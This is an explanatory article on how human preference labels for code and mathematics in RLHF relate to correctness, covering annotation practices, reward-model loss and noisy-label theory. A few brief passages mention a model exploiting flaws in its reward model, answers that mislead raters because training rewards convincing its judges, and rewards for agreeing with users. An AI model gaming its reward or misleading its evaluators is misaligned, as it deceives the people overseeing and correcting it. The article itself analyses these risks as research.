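# How much correctness information human preference labels on code and mathematics contain

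## What a preference label is and what correctness means

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build chat models collect many of these labels, train a second model to predict them, and tune the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning.

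People's preferences are the only standard of quality for much of what they ask of a chat model, such as poems. Answers to coding and mathematics problems can also be right or wrong, and one can often check which without asking for anybody's opinion, for example by testing whether a function returns the right values. This raises the question of how much preference labels on code and mathematics reveal about which answer is correct. An annotator (anyone who gives such labels, from a paid crowdworker to a volunteer user) may choose an answer because it is right, or because it reads better, explains more or sounds surer, and the label is the same in either case.

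### Two functions for the median

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, and an annotator has two answers to compare. Answer A consists of code and nothing else:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Answer B has a description, comments and clearer names:

```python
def median(numbers):
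    """Return the median (middle value) of a list of numbers."""
    # Step 1: sort a copy, leaving the original list unchanged
    ordered = sorted(numbers)

    # Step 2: find the position of the middle element
    middle = len(ordered) // 2

    # Step 3: return the element at that position
    return ordered[middle]
```

Below the code, Answer B adds that the function returns the exact middle value and works for lists of any length, including lists with duplicates and negative numbers.

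Answer A is right. The sign `//` divides and rounds down, so for a list of odd length both positions in the last line point to the same middle element, and for a list of even length they point to the two middle elements, which the function averages. Answer B always returns the single element at position `n // 2`, counting from zero. That is the median when the length is odd. For `[1, 3, 5, 7]` it returns 5, and the median is 4. (The documentation of Python's *statistics* module happens to use this same list, with the result 4.0.)

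The error does not appear on every list of even length. For `[1, 3, 3, 7]`, the two middle values are equal and Answer B correctly returns 3, so an annotator who tries a few lists could easily miss the error. The Python documentation recommends a "low" or "high" median for data that can be ordered but not added, and Answer B computes the high one. It would be correct for a slightly different request. Correctness depends on the specification, and here the user asked for the median of numbers.

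### From a comparison to a reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference labels. Crowdworkers wrote a message to a model, saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them rely on their own intuitions about helpfulness and did not expect them to check facts much. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a slight preference could count as much as an emphatic one.

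For InstructGPT, an early model of this type, OpenAI's annotators instead ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ comparisons, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36. The annotators also filled in a form with twelve fields, including overall quality, failure to follow the instruction and invented facts. The form had no field specifically for whether code runs or a calculation is correct.

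Interfaces also differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie option. On an eight-point scale, an annotator who finds two answers equally correct must still choose one for a reason other than correctness.

The model that developers train on these labels is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score, and the scores should predict which answer people would prefer. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this number. To connect scores with labels, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert sets it out, each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is the share of $i$ in their combined strength. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns strengths into scores that can take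 any value:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when $i$ leads by 1, and about 0.95 when $i$ leads by 3.

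Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the reward model with parameters $\theta$ incurs the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

and the training procedure lowers the average of this loss over all the labels. Say that a half-trained reward model scores Answer A at 1 and Answer B at 2. If the annotator marked B, the loss is about 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator marked A, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger, because the label was more surprising. For rankings, OpenAI averaged the loss over all the comparisons from one prompt and processed them together, since comparisons from a single ranking depend heavily on one another and the reward model overfitted when the developers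 shuffled them into one pool.

The formula doesn't refer to correctness. If seven in ten annotators choose Answer B, the average loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_B - r_A) = 0.7$, that is, when B's score is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore give B, the wrong function, the higher score. It would be working as intended, since Bai and colleagues state the aim as scores that predict the probability that humans will prefer one response to another. The reward model can learn about correctness only through the annotators' preferences.

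The last step of RLHF uses the scores to change the chat model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on answers that people had written, then trained the reward model, and then adjusted the fine-tuned model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves skills from earlier training, the quantity to maximise is the average of

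$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before this step and $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model under training. Each gives the probability of writing $y$ in reply to $x$. The logarithm grows as the new model gives an answer a higher probability than the old one did, so the second term penalises moving away from the old model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI added this term to limit how far the model could exploit flaws in the reward model. The prompts in this step have no human labels. If the reward model has learned to score commented code higher, it does so on every programming prompt, and no annotator runs the code to check it.

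### What counts as correct

Testing whether preference labels follow correctness requires ground truth, a standard of correctness that does not depend on the label. This standard varies with the kind of answer, and in each case it is a practical proxy for correctness.

For code, the usual ground truth is a test suite, a list of inputs with the outputs that a correct program must give. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and they counted a function as correct if it passed the tests. They argued against the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same thing. For example, a median function that handles odd and even lengths in separate branches looks quite unlike Answer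 A but is just as correct, while Answer B might share most of its text with a correct solution despite being wrong.

But a test suite checks only the inputs it contains. A suite that ran the median functions on `[5]`, `[3, 1, 2]` and `[1, 3, 3, 7]` would pass both answers, and adding `[1, 3, 5, 7]` would distinguish them. Real suites have similar gaps, which is why *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with hundreds of additional tests per problem. The *EvalPlus Poster* reports defects even in HumanEval's reference solutions.

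For numerical mathematics, the ground truth is a known final answer. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tasks for language models, includes finding the median. The prompt contains a list of numbers, the rule for lists of even length and a required answer format. For 1, 3, 5 and 7, the key would be 4. This is easy to check, but the key covers only the final answer. The mean of these numbers is also 4, so a solution that used the mean instead of the median would get full marks on this problem.

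*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on shortcuts of this kind in science benchmarks, tested prompts with a stricter standard. One gives no credit for a correct value unless the reasoning proves that the value must be the answer. Another forbids guessing a plausible answer and then only verifying it. The difference between a correct answer and sound reasoning also matters for training. Some developers train an "outcome reward model" directly on whether final answers are right, without preference labels, and Lambert points out that this process misses reasoning errors whenever the final answer is correct.

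A proof has no final value to look up, so the ground truth is usually the judgement of an expert who checks the argument. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, since software can verify them. A reference proof helps less than an answer key because a proof can be correct without matching it. The grading instructions in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), for example, require graders to accept a different method if its reasoning holds. They also count a claim as correct only if the proof justifies it adequately, and graders have to judge how much justification is adequate.

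Grading rules differ on whether a proof with a minor omission counts as correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs by language models, counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and deducts one point for omissions such as an easily settled edge case. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), on a model for mathematical reasoning, uses a scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, with 0.5 for a generally correct solution that omits some details or contains minor errors. Suppose a proof that the median minimises the total distance to the numbers in a list is sound except that it doesn't cover lists of one element. It would probably count as correct under the first rule and score 0.5 under the second. So when a study of annotators uses proofs, part of any disagreement between labels and ground truth may come from the grading rule.

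### Three ways a label can lose correctness

A pair of answers is mixed when one answer is correct and the other is not. The two median functions are a mixed pair. Only mixed pairs can show whether a label follows correctness. Developers who have ground truth can create such pairs without an annotator. In mathematics, Lambert notes, the chosen response can be a correct answer and the rejected response an incorrect one. When a person chooses, the label can fail to reflect correctness in three ways, and a study that detects one of them may miss the others.

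Few of the pairs in a dataset may be mixed, with one correct answer and one wrong one. Answer A and the version with two branches, for example, are both correct, so a label on that pair can only record a preference for one style. Lambert notes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, but may be one of several correct answers or the least bad of several wrong ones. Such labels may still teach a reward model something useful about clarity or tone. Researchers can find out how many pairs are not mixed by running the tests on both answers in every pair, or checking both against the answer key, but not by experimenting on annotators.

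An annotator shown a mixed pair may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes several possible reasons. People make simple mistakes when they are short of time or attention, and they may lack information that the model had. The paper classes both problems as tractable. Some tasks are also too hard for people to evaluate, and answers can mislead people because training rewards a model for whatever convinces its judges. The paper classes these two problems as fundamental.

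An annotator could misjudge the median pair in most of these ways: by skimming, by not knowing the rule for even lengths, or by believing Answer B's claim that it works for lists of any length. Measuring this kind of loss requires mixed pairs with known ground truth. It also requires asking annotators which answer is *correct*, because their choice of which is better also depends on everything else they care about. Varying their time, their expertise and whether they can run the code helps too, because an error that disappears with ten more minutes needs a different remedy from one that doesn't.

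The annotator may also see the error and mark Answer B anyway, perhaps because the user seems to be a beginner, the explanation is useful, and the bug takes one line to fix. This label accurately records which answer the annotator thought was better, so it isn't a mistake. The instructions may even favour it. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, for example, put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted during training. Giving the annotator more time or a Python interpreter would not change the label, though different instructions might.

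Detecting this requires asking the same person to judge the same pair for both correctness and preference, then counting how often the two judgements differ. A study could instead remove the comments from Answer B, or add comments to Answer A, and see whether the labels change. But if they do, the comments may have changed what the annotators believed about correctness or only what they liked, and the separate question about correctness is needed to distinguish these. A label for Answer A is also hard to interpret on its own, because it may come from someone who never noticed the bug and happens to like short code.

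## How preference labels on code and mathematics are collected

Developers disclose little about how they collect preference labels. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Enough is public about four collections to compare them. Anthropic's helpfulness data and the labels behind OpenAI's InstructGPT date from 2022. The other two, HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) and its larger successor, come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor and includes its annotation guidelines.

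| Collection | Size | Annotators | Code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 answers each | About 40 contractors | Code a "tiny minority"; no category for either |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | About 118,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers and freelancers | Almost no code |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | 3 to 5 per pair | Code prompts excluded |
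| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 people in four pools, 3 to 5 per pair | 21.9% code; 12.2% science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) |

### Generalists who saw little code

OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It mainly wanted people who would notice harmful text and respect the preferences of different groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists four selection criteria: agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, agreement with their rankings of answers, the quality of the candidate's replies to sensitive prompts, and the candidate's self-assessment of the groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. Only the ranking test could have involved programming or mathematics, and only if the sampled prompts included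 them. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and seven had a master's.

Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI sorted them by use into ten categories, and the largest were generating text (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%). A programming question could presumably fit several of these categories.

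When a task needed special knowledge, OpenAI generally told the contractors to skip it. This rule should have prevented some guessing, but it would also have removed harder code from the data. It also relies on annotators to recognise what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of the rule for lists of even length has no obvious reason to skip the median question. OpenAI also mentions that some contractors, instead of skipping, used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak.

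Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, so the data covers whatever they chose to ask about. Bai and colleagues never told the annotators to test the model's coding ability, and thought most of them probably had little coding expertise. As a result, the data contains no significant amount of code.

Anthropic did not select workers for technical skill either. It recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the roughly 20 most prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep by reading workers' conversations and judging how sophisticated and varied they were. They did not filter anyone by the quality of their labels, because they conjectured that people who wrote well would also be better judges of which answer was helpful. This is plausible for advice or explanations, but it is much less clear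 that people who write well are also better at noticing an error in code such as `n // 2`.

These two collections are early and well documented, but they provide very little evidence about labels on code, because hardly any of their annotators were choosing between two programs.

### Programmers and graduates

NVIDIA left code out of HelpSteer2-Preference but made it a large part of the successor. Scale AI recruited separate pools of annotators for general, STEM and code prompts, and the company Translated recruited a multilingual pool. Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and STEM annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject. About 59% of the STEM annotators lived in the United States and 17% in Britain, while the code annotators were more widely spread, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

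To keep code out of the other pools, NVIDIA also required annotators without a programming background to flag any task that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code, or in which either answer contained such code. The guidelines give a Python function for Fibonacci numbers as an example. Under this rule, only someone who had worked as a programmer would have judged the two median functions. The guidelines contain no equivalent flag for mathematics, so annotators in the general pool had no instruction to pass on mathematical problems.

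The code prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered. Python accounted for 38.2% of them, web languages such as JavaScript for 23.3%, and a dozen other languages for the rest. The tasks were longer than the median question. The conversation before the two answers averaged 3,343 characters. Each answer averaged 2,101 characters and usually mixed code with explanation.

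Two different models from a set of 17 answered each prompt. The models ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, so a fair number of the pairs were probably mixed. It is hard to know how many, because questions from users' conversations, unlike HumanEval problems, don't usually come with a test suite, and someone would have to write the tests before counting the mixed pairs.

### The place of correctness in the instructions

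A skilled annotator can still choose the wrong program if the instructions favour something other than correctness. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness only in the training labels. In its final evaluations, contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first unless one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law. It is unclear how this rule applies to Answer B, the commented median function, because one careful contractor might call it slightly less truthful than Answer A and another might call it wrong.

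Anthropic's researchers expected little fact-checking, but on a page of advanced instructions they asked workers to check specific claims and warned them, in bold type, not to reward the model for saying something false. Workers still often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Bai and colleagues remark that this is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to catch, since workers only have to follow the link. Finding a bug usually takes more effort, so the instruction to check claims does not establish that workers followed it.

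Under NVIDIA's much more detailed guidelines, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then chose one of six levels of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked neither answer as valid. They were supposed to base the preference first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness and completeness, and then on clarity. Within correctness and completeness, following the user's instructions ranked above factual accuracy. Length and complexity were supposed to matter only when everything else was equal, and in a tie annotators were to lean slightly towards the shorter answer.

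Correctness ranks high, but the label does not always show whether it influenced the choice. NVIDIA told annotators to choose "much better" when one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, and also when the answers had major differences in readability and formatting.

Annotators for the code pool also had to judge whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established style. In the median pair, an annotator who finds the bug should choose Answer A, because B contains a major mistake, while one who misses it should choose B, because it has the comments that the guidelines call for. Both have followed the instructions, so the label depends on whether the annotator noticed the bug.

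Each annotator also gave a reason of one or two sentences, and Wang and colleagues counted keywords in these reasons. Words they associated with correctness appeared in 55.1% of the reasons for code, 62.4% for STEM and 49.4% for general prompts. Among the reasons for code, 54.0% included words about clarity and structure, and 38.0% mentioned length or detail, which the researchers attribute partly to the instruction about comments.

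These counts are a rough guide. The researchers note that the method misses many relevant reasons, so an annotator may have considered correctness without using any of the listed words. The list also includes "complete", "informative" and "missing", which an annotator could easily use to describe an explanation without judging whether the program works.

### Tools and time

NVIDIA allowed its annotators to check claims with a search engine but prohibited them from using language models. The guidelines do not mention running code. Annotators with software engineering experience may well have run it anyway, but the dataset doesn't record who ran both programs and who only skimmed them. For judging correctness, whether the annotator ran the code might be the most useful thing to know about a label.

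Even less information is available about how much time workers spend, but how they are paid gives some indication of their incentives. Anthropic paid its Upwork freelancers by the hour and its Mechanical Turk workers by the task. It found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage high-quality conversations, while pay by the task encouraged quicker ones. Among the regular workers, those on Mechanical Turk produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, although the two groups were similar in size. Anthropic adjusted pay for slow tasks, for example by raising the rate when a model took longer to respond, but a worker paid by the task still earns nothing extra for testing a function on several inputs before choosing.

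NVIDIA's guidelines asked annotators to write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer, as well as a short reason for their preference. Explaining a rating probably makes people read more closely, but they can still write the explanation without running the code.

Annotators also may not know what the user needed. OpenAI's contractors had to infer the intention behind a stranger's prompt and could not see where the answer would be used. They might therefore judge code against a different specification from the one the user had in mind.

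Chat applications avoid this problem when they ask users to choose between two answers. Lambert gives as examples ChatGPT and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site for comparing models where users can also declare a tie. A user who needs the function knows its purpose and may discover the bug by using the code, but has usually chosen an answer by then. According to Lambert, companies may use these choices to train models or only to evaluate them, depending on the application. He also mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should label the answers, since they may reward a model for agreeing with them.

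### How often annotators agree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people choosing between two answers agree about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The paper did not measure this range itself but summarised figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published two years earlier, and those figures measure different things.

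The contractors who produced OpenAI's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same sources but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The higher agreement among unscreened contractors is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the training data does not show which pairs people would have disagreed about.

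Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 examples. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, but they suspected the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

When Anthropic's crowdworkers reviewed each other's choices, those who often wrote about difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between answers became harder as the conversations became more sophisticated. Anthropic stopped using these scores to measure worker quality. Agreement might also be lower on difficult code, but the data contains too little code to show this.

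The 2024 paper also looked for doubtful labels in Anthropic's data by training ten reward models on the same comparisons and averaging their scores. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the annotator had rejected. In one of these pairs, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

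As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported that label, and on 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. This is good evidence that the data contains careless labels. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because GPT-4 can be wrong, and because all ten reward models were trained on labels from the same annotators and would reproduce any preference that most of those annotators shared.

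For code and STEM there are separate figures only from HelpSteer3-Preference. They use a different measure, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance. The version that NVIDIA used also gives partial credit for near misses:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator gave the label $i$ and another gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if they had chosen independently. Because the gap between the two labels is squared, a disagreement between "better" and "much better" lowers the score only slightly, while a reversal lowers it a lot. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were 0.897 for code, 0.894 for STEM, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for the multilingual pool.

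In these figures, programmers agree about code as well as other people agree about everyday questions, and far better than the annotators of 2022 did, but NVIDIA calculated the figures after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair it kept only the three labels closest to one another. If those three were more than two points apart, it discarded the whole pair. It also dropped every pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. Wang and colleagues name this filtering as one reason for the high values, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

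Suppose five programmers judge the median pair on NVIDIA's scale, where −3 means that Answer A is much better and +3 that Answer B is. Two of them try a list of even length, find the bug and mark −3. The others like the comments and mark +1, +2 and +2. The procedure keeps only these last three labels, averages them to 1.67 and rounds to +2. The published label therefore favors the wrong function, and the remaining annotators agree almost perfectly. If the two who marked −3 had instead been careless, the same procedure would have improved the label. The published agreement rates are not enough to determine which case is more common, because that depends on how many programmers typically find a bug.

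### Buying labels in 2025 and 2026

Most large developers buy labels from specialised companies. In Lambert's account, the buyer and seller first negotiate detailed instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. The buyer uses the first batches to calibrate the instructions and expects to discard more of them than of the later ones. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in such demand that buyers have to reserve them weeks in advance.

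Developers also try to collect labels on answers from their newest model or closely related models, which keeps the labels relevant to the model in training. Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through 14 stages of data collection. But as models improve, obvious mistakes become rarer, and Bai and colleagues expected that people would then find it harder to identify the best answers. Annotators who could judge an earlier model's code well enough may therefore be unable to do so for a newer model.

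Demand for specialists seems to have continued even though models can now label answers themselves. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human experts, directly or through other companies, and took this as a sign that such data remains valuable. The hiring shows that these companies will pay for expertise, but not how much of the work consists of choosing between two answers. That share may be falling. Lambert reports that, beyond preference labels, developers now mainly use people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. And where an answer key or test suite exists, as in competitive programming, developers can reward a model for matching the key or passing the tests, without needing preference labels.

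Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is not public. Some of this secrecy is contractual, since data companies' standard terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data they buy.

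## How much correctness information a comparison can carry

The information a batch of labels carries about correctness depends on how many pairs are mixed (one correct answer and one incorrect) and how often annotators pick the correct answer in them. Information theory combines the two into one quantity, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no were equally likely.

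### Bits per label

Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the other. The pair is then mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$. In a mixed pair either answer is equally likely to be the right one, so an annotator who never errs supplies exactly one bit. An annotator who picks the correct answer with probability $q$ leaves some uncertainty, which is the binary entropy

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

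This is 0 when $q = 1$ and 1 when $q = 0.5$, where the label is no better than a coin toss. A label on a mixed pair therefore carries $1 - H(q)$ bits. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the label carries nothing about correctness. The average over all pairs is

$$I = 2p(1-p)\,[1 - H(q)].$$

With $p = 0.7$, a perfect label carries 0.42 bits. At $q = 0.85$ it carries about 0.16 bits, and at $q = 0.6$ about 0.012, so a label from the better annotator carries about thirteen times as much information as one from the worse annotator. These figures are calculated from illustrative values of $p$ and $q$. The real $q$ depends on the task, the annotator and the time available, and finding it takes experiments.

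Running a complete test suite on both answers would yield about 1.76 bits, much more than 0.42, because the results also distinguish two correct answers from two incorrect ones. An annotator who marked a tie on exactly the pairs that are not mixed would supply about 1.40 bits. A label also carries less information as models improve. At $p = 0.95$, fewer than one pair in ten is mixed, so a perfect label carries less than 0.1 bits.

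The formula makes two assumptions that real data often violate. The first is that one answer's correctness is independent of the other's. Two answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If a model always solves half of the prompts and solves the other half 40% of the time, its overall $p$ is still 0.7, but only 24% of the pairs are mixed, and a perfect label carries 0.24 bits instead of 0.42. The second assumption is that the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second, and that the annotator is equally accurate in both cases. When two different models wrote the answers and one of them is usually right, a developer who knows which model wrote which answer learns less from the label.

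*DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that solve problems together, proves that a judge's verdict on a single answer carries less than full information about correctness if the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. It therefore prioritizes running code where possible and treats execution as a lossless channel, which is accurate only if the tests cover every relevant input.

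Bits also don't measure how useful a label is for training. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives a small image-labelling example in which two corrections each supply one bit, but one reduces the weighted prediction error by 1/2 and the other by 1/8, because some pixels count for more in the evaluation. Similarly, a bit about a bug that recurs in thousands of programs is presumably worth more than a bit about a rare bug.

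### Random error

If annotators err at random and independently, combining their votes improves accuracy. At $q = 0.85$, a majority of five picks the correct answer 97% of the time. At $q = 0.6$, it takes about 65 votes to reach 95%. NVIDIA's three to five annotators per pair would be enough at $q = 0.85$, but at $q = 0.6$ a majority of five would be right only 68% of the time.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that most public datasets have just one label per pair. They calculated that when 30% to 70% of annotators prefer an answer, estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the share and the required confidence. They consider this workload unacceptable.

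Developers don't necessarily need repeated votes, however. A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so a random error on one pair can cancel against labels on similar pairs. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out what this costs. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model on the labels directly, without a separate reward model, but they show that their method also applies to reward models. They assume that every pair has a true preference and that chance reverses each label with the same known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. If $\mathcal{L}(c, r)$ is the usual loss for a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$, their corrected loss is

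$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c, r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r, c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

The second term subtracts the loss for the opposite label, in proportion to how often labels are wrong. Averaged over the random reversals, the result equals the loss on clean labels. The error in the trained model's $d$ parameters after $n$ labels is then at most of the order of

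$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

so matching the quality of clean labels takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many noisy ones. If the true preference were always for the correct answer, $\varepsilon$ would be $1-q$. The multiplier would be about 2 at $q = 0.85$ and 25 at $q = 0.6$. The information formula gives similar ratios, about 2.6 and 34, because $1 - H(q)$ also shrinks roughly with the square of $2q - 1$ as $q$ approaches one half.

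In their experiment, a small language model wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as ground truth, with positive reviews counting as better. The researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 on these labels, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. With a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the scores were 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it, and 0.99 on clean labels.

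Other experiments found similar results. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the rate of randomly reversed labels from 10% to 30% reduced DPO's win rate against a reference model only from 83.0% to 79.6%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports training on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which had been reversed by Bradley–Terry noise. The scaling trend remained, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels may require more comparisons before the errors average out.

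This is a good reason to think that labels with a low $q$ can still be useful. If the errors are random, a weak signal mainly means that more labels are needed. But Ray Chowdhury and colleagues must also assume that the training answers vary enough in every feature that matters. If no pair contained a function that fails on lists of even length, for example, additional labels could not directly teach a reward model to recognise that bug.

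### Systematic error

More labels don't help when the errors lean the same way. Consider the median functions again, and suppose that annotators choose as if each answer had the score

$$0.4 \times \text{correctness} + 1 \times \text{presentation},$$

where correctness is 1 or 0, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in scores into a probability. The low weight on correctness could mean that annotators often miss the bug, or that they see it and don't mind much. These weights are again illustrative.

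| Presentation | One vote picks the correct answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer better by one unit | 80% | 90% | Over 99% |
| Equal | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Wrong answer better by one unit | 35% | 29% | Under 1% |

The last row describes the original pair if Answer B's comments and description are worth one unit. A single annotator then picks the wrong function 65% of the time, and a majority of three picks it 71% of the time. Sixty-five votes would be enough to overcome random error at $q = 0.6$, but here the wrong function wins almost every time with that many votes.

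The votes in this example are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely on the same pair. All the annotators can still share a bias, such as a preference for code with comments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how many votes it takes to compare chat models, also treats votes as independent. It reports negligible correlation between votes for well-sampled pairs of models and notes that any correlation would only increase the number of votes required.

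Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into three components:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ comes from item $j$, $\rho_i$ from the stable tendencies of annotator $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from circumstances on occasion $t$, such as tiredness. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an annotator without medical expertise twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. In another, an annotator answers an easy question about Venus correctly once and incorrectly the next time. They found evidence of all three components in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate.

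Asking the same person again reduces error from circumstances, and asking other people reduces error from individual tendencies if those tendencies differ. They may not differ enough in Anthropic's early data, where about 20 workers supplied most of the comparisons. Neither method removes error that comes from the item itself, such as code that fails only on some lists but comes with a confident description.

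The theory of noisy preferences mostly leaves out errors of this last kind. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy labels, assumes that every label is equally likely to be reversed. It argues that different error rates for the two possible labels would make no difference, because swapping the answers' positions also swaps the label. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a similar argument and allows two error rates, both below one half. This deals with annotators who favour whichever answer comes first, but not with those who favour answers with comments, because the comments move with the answer when the positions are swapped.

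*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a more realistic model, in which errors are more likely on examples that are hard to classify. But the errors still depend only on the features that separate preferred from rejected answers on average, so the model does not include a separate effect of comments.

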